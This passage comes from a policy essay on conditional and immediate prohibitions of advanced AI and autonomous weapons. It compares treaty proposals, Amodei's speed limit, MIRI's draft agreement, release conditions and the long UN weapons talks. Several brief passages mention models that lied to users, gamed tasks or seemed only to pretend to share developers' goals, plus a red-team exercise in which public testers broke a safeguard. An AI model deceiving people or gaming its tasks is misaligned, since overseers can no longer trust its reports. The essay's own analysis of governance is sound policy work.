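The institutes would also have to trust one another. Each may be able to run the most revealing tests only on models built in its own country, because these tests need security clearances and deep access. China would then have to accept an American institute's finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa, even though each institute would belong to a government that wants its own companies to succeed.

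Several of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use more than one threshold. Under Bilge's proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10^25. Cass-Beggs and others use levels of risk instead of compute, and would prohibit development above the highest level until adequate safety and control measures were available. In the proposals that give compute figures, restrictions start between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold is therefore at the top of the range, although crossing it has much milder consequences.

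### A month to write the rules

Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched a plan that combines a pause with a conference. Both would be triggered by the start of an intelligence explosion, a speed-up in technology comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A panel of leading experts would decide when it had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once the panel decided that the explosion had begun.

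During that month, it would host a convention on the problems that explosive progress might bring. Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and protecting democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. Other countries could take part if they also verifiably paused, though the United States would probably still have the final say.

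The plan's main attraction is that it turns a gradual process into a single declared emergency, which politicians find easier to respond to. By then they would also understand the danger better and could use AI to help them deliberate. Losing a month would matter little to the United States if its lead were much longer than that.

Forethought argues that even a country about to gain enormous power would have reason to pause, because pausing would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it. This is plausible if the panel acts early, while rivals can still do serious damage. The plan would not help if the explosion took only days. One reader of the proposal worried that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually.

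A month is very little time for so much work. The members of the International Seabed Authority missed a two-year deadline for rules on mining alone. Forethought hopes that experts would draft most of the texts beforehand and that the delegates could extend the pause. But unless they agree to extend it, development resumes even if they have written no treaties. A government that prefers no rules can therefore wait for the pause to end, which makes the plan close to a requirement to consult during a brief pause.

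In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits, with robust enforcement. Its examples include both uses, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, and abilities, such as an AI copying itself without human control. A ban on a use can start at once without a trigger, but a limit on an ability that models do not yet have would lie dormant until someone detected that ability. It would therefore need evaluators and a body with the authority to act on their findings. The call leaves most of these choices to governments, which may have helped it attract so many signatures, but governments would have to make them when writing a treaty.

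### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". The first three would produce the evidence needed for a conditional prohibition. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model.

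The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei wanted a well-defined procedure for this, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubted that contested judgements could be avoided while the science of risk assessment was so weak. He still supported the power, because the alternative was to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

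The speed limit, a more precise rule, would bar a company for 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Detecting the trigger would require only comparing the model with earlier ones. But "significantly" has not been defined yet, and a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

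Two estimates suggest that the wait would slow AI only moderately. Lifland estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, would delay it by 37 days. They used a model of AI progress from Lifland's group, so the two estimates are not independent. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the best earlier model, which would be only slightly worse.

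Amodei had written in September that gaining "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 126 days, or 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would take a wait of about 174 days (365 ÷ 2.1). The wait would probably need to be longer than that, because the delay gained per day seems to fall as the wait gets longer, from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than its initial length.

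The fifth principle comes closest to Karnofsky's original rule. The government would block training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. In effect, Amodei was asking Congress for a broader version of the promise that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. The request fits the company's complaint that it could not stop alone, since a law would also bind its American rivals.

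Amodei did not want Congress to use such a law to block stricter state rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports his view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Lifland thought the whole plan relied too much on a domestic slowdown. He expected making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China would last. He therefore wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume research only if the negotiations failed.

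### Bans that would start at once

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would from the start prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute in the largest runs of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. MIRI rejects waiting for a capability threshold because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

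The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and developers use 40 per cent of this capacity, 16 chips would pass the 10^22 limit in about 18 days but take about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but could hardly carry out a prohibited run.

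An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Inspectors would enforce its limits on research into better algorithms by checking that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. If a country persisted in building superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the work. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

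The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke these rules would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison.

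The bill's biggest problem is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines it partly as AI that equals or surpasses people's mental abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. MIRI's definition requires AI to be smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, whereas the bill requires it only to equal them across a broad range. The bill does not specify how broad that range must be, or whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

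*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Judging by the summary's wording, this is largely right. Amodei wrote the same month that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", and a prosecutor could quote that sentence. If supporters mean something far beyond current chatbots, the bill needs to specify that, as it would create a criminal law. A mistake would have severe consequences because the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

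The summary's alternative test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This test matches the danger much better and probably would not cover current models. But no one could safely run the full test, so the agency would have to rely on weaker evidence. According to *Reason*, the bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress.

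The 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute avoids some of these drafting problems because it is a demand, not a law. Bengio and Hinton both signed it, a year and a half after proposing if-then policies in *Science*. These positions are compatible because a government could ban superintelligence now and attach conditional safeguards to weaker models. The statement does not specify who would decide when its two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public support, have been met.

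| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Restriction | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* article, 2024 | Capability milestones, not yet specified | Governments | Stricter rules, up to a halt | Slower progress or adequate safety |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | Safety institutes | A pause in the model's development | Not specified |
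| One-month pause | The start of an intelligence explosion | A panel of experts | No frontier development in the United States | One month, unless extended |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Left to governments | Left to governments | Certain uses and abilities | Not specified |
| Amodei's speed limit | A significantly more capable model | An agency could extend the wait | No use of the model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
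| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model reaches a threshold | The government | No training or deployment | Matching safety and security |
| MIRI's draft | None: starts at once | A council led by the United States and China | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and limits on research | A proven science of alignment, and other conditions |
| Sanders–Casar pause | None: starts at once | Congress and a new agency | No advanced AI development | A working agency with rules |
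| Sanders–Casar ban | None: starts at once | A new agency | No superintelligence | None |
| 2025 statement | None: starts at once | Not specified | No superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |

### How would a ban end?

The conditions for lifting restrictions have received less attention than the restrictions themselves, but a government may refuse to sign an agreement if it cannot see how the agreement would end. A treaty with no exit clause is hard to leave lawfully. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can generally withdraw from such a treaty only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under strict conditions.

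Finke considered an agreement between NATO countries and China that caps training compute, and judged the possible release conditions by four standards: accuracy, verifiability, respect for national sovereignty, and success in earlier treaties. Finke thought accuracy mattered most. None of the types he examined scored high on both accuracy and verifiability:

- A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but the date has no connection with the danger. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also spend the last months preparing to race.
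- An absence of AI incidents is fairly easy to check, but says little about models that the agreement has kept people from building. Someone who wanted the ban to continue could also cause an incident deliberately.
- A single global AI project would reduce competition. But if the agreement required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing.
- Progress in safety research and in society's defences tracks the danger best, but experts disagree about how much is enough.

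A reasonable safety test can mislead. In one case, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, though many succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, governments might have lifted a restriction because of a defence that soon failed. A better condition would require the defence to withstand public testing over a long period, but a test on one model may still reveal little about a more capable successor.

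Experts could also certify that development was safe enough. Finke suggests a council of AI safety researchers, but notes that governments might weigh the risks differently and resent its power. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a published list of technical problems. This would be easier to verify, but it would assume that the list was complete.

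Finke recommends that governments cap compute for five years and set up an organisation to propose release conditions during that time. If governments could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

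Five years of research would probably produce better conditions than anyone could write today. But the agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue it, so a government that wants to resume development only has to reject every proposal until the agreement expires. If the cap instead remained until the parties agreed to raise it, that government would gain nothing by rejecting proposals. However, one cautious state could then hold all the others back indefinitely, and fewer states would sign.

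A prohibition tied directly to capability could partly avoid the problem of deciding when to lift a ban. Under Karnofsky's rule, the restriction on a model ends when its safeguards are adequate, so governments do not need to decide when AI in general has become safe. Finke accepts that restrictions that captured the danger accurately might not need separate conditions for lifting them, but prefers a compute cap because nobody can yet specify capabilities in a way that resists manipulation. A compute cap is easier to check than a capability limit but harder to end.

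### Where governments stand

Governments have so far agreed mainly to share information and talk. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation, and that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

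On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call set no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. A framework finished at that deadline would come almost a year after the date set in the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

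## Do conditional bans answer the objection that it is too early to ban?

People who call a ban premature usually make one or more of four claims: that the harm is speculative, that a ban would give up real benefits, that nobody can yet define what to ban, and that governments lack the political will. A conditional prohibition answers the first two claims fairly well. It postpones the other two problems, since governments will still need a definition to word the trigger and political will to enforce the ban.

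David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments could easily change how it develops but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

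Opponents of an early ban emphasise how little anyone knows about a technology at the start, and supporters emphasise how hard the technology becomes to control later. Together, these two problems are called Collingridge's dilemma. Under a conditional prohibition, governments would agree on the rule while control is still easy and apply it once they know more.

### Speculative harm and lost benefits

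Russia argued in November 2017 that the "lack of working samples" was the main problem in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017). *Too Early for a Ban* (Evans, 2018) reports that Britain's defence ministry thought such weapons were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all". Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, found Russia's position odd because Russian companies said they were developing the weapons. Kalashnikov was already marketing some that could aim and fire by themselves.

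The same claim became common in American AI policy during the debate over SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described academics, executives and politicians who called for "evidence-based" policy, by which they often meant no rules on catastrophic risks until someone had shown the risks were real. It conceded that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a biological weapon. But the clearest evidence would be an attack with such a weapon, which the rules are supposed to prevent.

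A conditional prohibition answers this objection by relying on earlier evidence, a test showing that a model has the ability, and it imposes little burden if no model ever does. This is a good answer as long as the test detects the ability before anyone uses it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, warned that it may be impossible to get well-grounded answers about some risks until clearly dangerous systems exist.

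The United States made the most detailed case about lost benefits. Its 2018 paper for the autonomous weapons talks, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, listed five ways autonomy could spare civilians. Munitions could disarm themselves. Software could spot civilians in hours of video, and it could also predict the effects of a strike. Weapons could find and hit their targets more accurately. Robots could scout ahead, so soldiers would less often have to return fire in a hurry. The United States concluded that states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it.

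A narrow ban would still allow most of the weapons in these examples. The paper cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Those bombs were far more accurate than the earlier ones, but people had chosen the target. The example supports the use of precise weapons but gives little evidence about machines that decide whom to attack.

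MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that its ban would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, and Karnofsky worried that premature regulation could obstruct progress. A conditional prohibition postpones this loss and may avoid it altogether, but the loss may be larger if it comes. A model able to coach a novice through making a biological weapon would probably also be very useful to medical researchers, who might depend on it by the time it was banned. Karnofsky's original rule eases this problem because the restriction ends once the safeguards are adequate.

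### Definitions and political will

In its 2017 statement, Russia called autonomous weapons a wide and complex class that people understood only roughly. The following April, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (Russian Federation, 2018) said that a good definition should anticipate future developments, make sense to every kind of expert and leave civilian research alone. It should also exclude all existing military systems, however automated, and avoid sorting weapons into "bad" and "good". A definition that met all these conditions would be very hard to write, and a ban based on it would not restrict any system Russia already had. The United States reached a similar result with a different argument, that it was premature and counterproductive to define the weapons with a view to banning them.

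A conditional prohibition doesn't avoid this problem, because its trigger has to be defined, and governments can define it differently. Suppose that in 2018 governments had agreed to a ban that would start when the first autonomous weapon was ready for use. Britain defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", so the ban might not have started for decades under its definition. The Pentagon's definition covered any weapon that could select and attack targets without further human input once activated. The ban would have started immediately under that definition, since the American paper described guns that shoot down incoming rockets as "defensive autonomous weapons".

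Transformer raised the same difficulty about AI, applying the prematurity objection to the trigger instead of the ban. It supported if-then commitments and called for governments to make companies adopt and keep them. But it argued that writing particular triggers into law was premature, because too little was known about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and which safeguards would work.

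Karnofsky explains why governments should take the objection seriously. A company can publish a rough policy and revise it every few months as it learns. Each change to a law means a new political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power, and an agency with the authority to revise rules is itself hard to abolish. He suggested requiring companies to publish risk management practices with certain features, such as outside audits, and leaving the details to them. California's SB 53 later took roughly this approach. But a company that writes its own trigger can also weaken it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A legislature has to choose between a trigger that may be wrong for years and one that the restricted company controls.

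Claims about political will are mostly predictions. Defense One's *We're Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots* (2017) called a binding treaty "almost inconceivable" at that stage because the forum for the talks works by consensus. After Anthropic rewrote its policy, Karnofsky said support for slowing AI as needed to make it safe had fallen well short of his hopes. He had seen almost no support for slowing it immediately and somewhat more for rules based on testing. A critic in the same discussion disagreed, arguing that nobody had worked out how to connect a capability test to lawmaking.

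A dormant rule requires less of governments on the day they sign, so it should be easier to pass. But they will also need political will later, to enforce the ban when a company or an army has something valuable to lose. The American deficit limits show how easily a legislature can cancel a restriction it once supported.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the choice between an immediate and a conditional ban depends on. Suppose that a technology has a 20 per cent chance of becoming dangerous, and would do society 100 units of harm if it did. While a ban is in force, society loses 6 units of benefits. Governments manage to keep the ban half the time, and it prevents the harm only if they do.

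Without any ban, the expected damage is 20 (0.2 × 100). An immediate ban halves this but always costs 6:

*10 + 6 = 16*

A conditional ban helps only if someone detects the danger in time. Call the probability of this *d*. With that probability, the ban prevents half of the expected damage, which saves 10*d*. Society pays the 6 units only if the danger arrives and someone detects it, which adds 0.2 × 6 × *d*, or 1.2*d*. The expected cost is:

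*20 − 10d + 1.2d = 20 − 8.8d*

This is below 16 only if *d* is greater than about 0.45 (4 ÷ 8.8). The conditional ban is therefore better if governments would detect the danger in time at least 45 per cent of the time. The required figure changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Expected cost of banning now | Chance of timely detection needed for a conditional ban to be better |
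|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 45% |
| The chance of danger is 10% | 11 | Any, even zero |
| The chance of danger is 50% | 31 | 86% |
| The danger would cost 1,000 | 106 | 95% |
| A ban costs 2 | 12 | 83% |
| False alarms start the ban in 20% of the cases without danger | 16 | 56% |
| Governments keep the conditional ban 75% of the time | 16 | 29% |
| Governments keep the conditional ban 25% of the time | 16 | Impossible |

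At a 10 per cent chance of danger, an immediate ban is worse than doing nothing, which has an expected loss of 10. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely should therefore prefer a conditional ban to an immediate one even if the tests are poor, while someone who thinks it is likely or enormous should accept a conditional ban only if the tests are excellent. So two people who agree about how good the tests are can still disagree about whether to wait.

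The last two rows show the effect of governments' compliance with a ban that starts late. They might comply more because the danger has become plain, as with blinding lasers, or less because the technology has become valuable, as with aerial bombing. If they would keep the conditional ban only a quarter of the time, even perfect detection lowers its expected cost only to 16.2.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It uses a single figure for the harm a ban does, although an immediate ban would last longer and so would probably do more harm. In the model, a ban has no effect on how much people learn, but it might stop the research needed to recognise the danger, or give safety researchers time to catch up. The model also leaves out rivals who refuse to join and the option of banning now and lifting the ban later. Many people would also object to putting a number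 on a loss such as human extinction and multiplying it by a probability.

### Arguments against waiting

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments would probably set a threshold in the wrong place. Nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high would do massive harm, so the paper proposes a low limit of 10^24 FLOP. That is only slightly below the compute used for some models that were close to the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

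This argument is persuasive if the possible loss is as large as MIRI believes. Raising the damage in the model from 100 to 1,000 raises the detection rate a conditional ban needs from 45 to 95 per cent, and no current test of AI capabilities is nearly that reliable. MIRI considers even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters. It also says bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, so its case depends on superintelligence being an exception. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny has little reason to accept the drawbacks of an immediate ban. MIRI's own limit is also a guess, though a low guess would probably do less harm than a high one.

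Barnett argues more generally against waiting, because governments may lose the ability to act before they decide to use it. He sorts the ways this could happen by how easily they could be reversed. Some would be easier to reverse, since a state that refuses inspections may change its mind and AI companies may lose political influence. It would be harder to recover chips that have spread to many countries, or to restrict AI once people depend on it at work and at home. Some changes would be almost impossible to reverse, including the discovery of more efficient training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

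None of these changes has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, for example, so governments may learn only afterwards that a change has gone too far. This is a serious problem for a conditional prohibition, which works only if someone notices that the trigger has been reached and governments can still respond. Most work on capability thresholds concerns only whether someone notices.

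Barnett doesn't conclude that governments must ban AI development now. He recommends preparations that would keep a later ban possible:

- fit new chips with tamper-resistant devices that report their location;
- sell access to chips through large data centres and limit direct sales to small buyers;
- restrict exports of the equipment for making advanced chips;
- require developers to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns;
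- begin exchanging information about data centres and AI progress between the United States and China.

Collingridge recommended something similar. He doubted that better forecasting would solve his dilemma, and wanted societies to favour technologies and decisions that they could still correct later. If such preparations cost 1 unit in the model and raise the chance of timely detection and action from 40 to 70 per cent, the expected cost of a conditional ban, including the preparations, falls from 16.5 to 14.8, which makes the conditional ban better than an immediate one. The preparations must start straight away to have this effect. People who think it is too early for a ban could object to them too, since location tracking and limits on sales impose costs before anyone has shown that a ban is necessary. But these costs are much smaller than those of a ban, and governments could drop most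 of the measures if the danger never appeared.

Some critics of AI companies also imagine what a reasonable if-then commitment would have said in 2020. They suggest it might have required developers to pause if an AI system seemed deceptive or only pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. These critics want companies to honour such "retroactive" commitments by pausing until safety researchers agree on the right precautions and the companies have put them in place.

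The behaviour is well documented. MIRI cites models that lied to users or found unintended ways to complete a task, although their developers tried to prevent this. But it is easy to choose a threshold in hindsight from the warnings that came true. People in 2020 might also have named abilities that turned out to matter less than expected. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided this about a model's ability to copy itself. A hypothetical promise also binds nobody, and companies could reasonably say they would have worded it differently.

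The argument works better as a warning about people getting used to new capabilities. Without a written threshold, each new capability can seem only slightly more worrying than the last, and no point seems like the time to stop. A written trigger at least forces someone to explain why it no longer applies. This is a reason to agree on conditional rules early and to have a body other than the developer control any changes to them.

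Karnofsky has defended waiting most directly. In the discussion of Anthropic's new policy, he argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where the company's original policy implied it should stop. He thought the earlier pause would have deprived researchers of many chances to study how to make AI safe, because they learn much of this from capable models, and would have done almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

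The facts mostly support Karnofsky's view of 2023. METR's early tests were reassuring, and that year's models caused no catastrophe. But his comparison assumes that somebody does pause later. Anthropic had just removed its general promise to pause from its policy, and no government had replaced it. If the later pause never happens, the choice in 2023 was between pausing too early and not pausing at all. Karnofsky was also defending his employer's decision.

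His critic agreed that a short pause would have achieved little by itself, but thought an earlier one would have been valuable, mainly as practice that made later pauses more likely. The critic would once have chosen to halt at roughly the capabilities that models were likely to have in early 2027. But governments were nowhere near able to coordinate a halt by then, so the critic wanted to stop as soon as possible. The two therefore disagree less about when AI becomes dangerous than about whether governments could halt its development at the right moment if they had never done so before.

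### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are a real example of waiting. Members of the CCW, the convention that produced the laser ban, have discussed these weapons since 2013, according to PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024). They met informally until 2016, with no instructions about what the meetings should produce.

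The first formal meeting of government experts, in November 2017, was supposed to work on definitions. Delegates complained to Defense One that the chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gil, spent most of the five days on a general discussion of AI and stopped delegations that tried to return to definitions. Russia announced it would not accept any ban, moratorium or regulation. By April 2018, Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 26 states in favour of a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including China but no other permanent member of the Security Council. Six years later, Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) reported concern that the chance to regulate the weapons was shrinking rapidly.

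The delay brought some of the knowledge that opponents of an early ban had asked for. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that the expert group agreed by consensus on a description of the weapons on 4 September 2026. The description covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group also agreed on a set of elements for an instrument. The claim that nobody could define these weapons was therefore too strong, although governments took more than a decade to show it.

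Sari doubts that the description does much to clarify which systems it covers. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say beforehand which combination counts as the weapon. The description also depends on what a system can do, so equipment might count just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. For these reasons, a trigger based on this text would also be hard to apply.

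The harm has also become less speculative. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that, according to the UN, drones of all kinds caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. NPR says people still control these weapons from a distance, so the deaths are not direct evidence about machines that choose their own victims. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as already causing daily casualties in Ukraine. Observers still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

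Support for rules grew over the same period. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. By November, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That figure is not directly comparable with the 26 states that had backed an outright ban in 2018, because a ban is a stronger position.

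The countries that mattered most remained opposed. When the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On 21 November, delegates settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether the instrument would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, but the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, regretted it.

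In 2017 Russia emphasised that no working autonomous weapons existed. By 2026 that argument was no longer plausible, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous technologies. Its position on new rules had hardly changed. If the lack of evidence had been its real objection, better evidence should have made some difference. Proposing a conditional prohibition tests whether this objection is sincere, because someone who really believes a ban is premature should be able to say what evidence would justify one. Transformer suggested that those who call for evidence but refuse to say what would be enough may simply want to prevent regulation.

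Waiting also seems to have made agreement harder. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, autonomy has spread from a few weapons to sensors, drones and command networks, and few states will now prohibit what they see as the future of warfare. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminal groups and individuals can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. A treaty agreed in 2014 would have had to cover far fewer weapons. As Collingridge's dilemma describes, the technology became harder to control while governments were still trying to work out its effects.

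The delay alone did not cause the failure, though. The CCW works by consensus, and Russia's 2017 statement suggests that Russia would have blocked an early ban too. No one tried a conditional prohibition in these talks, so they show the harm of waiting without any rule, but not how a dormant ban would have worked. They do suggest that such a ban would have had to be in place before the weapons became useful, and that the CCW was a poor forum for agreeing on one. Even if the experts finish on time in 2028, fifteen years after the talks began, governments will still have to decide whether the text is legally binding.
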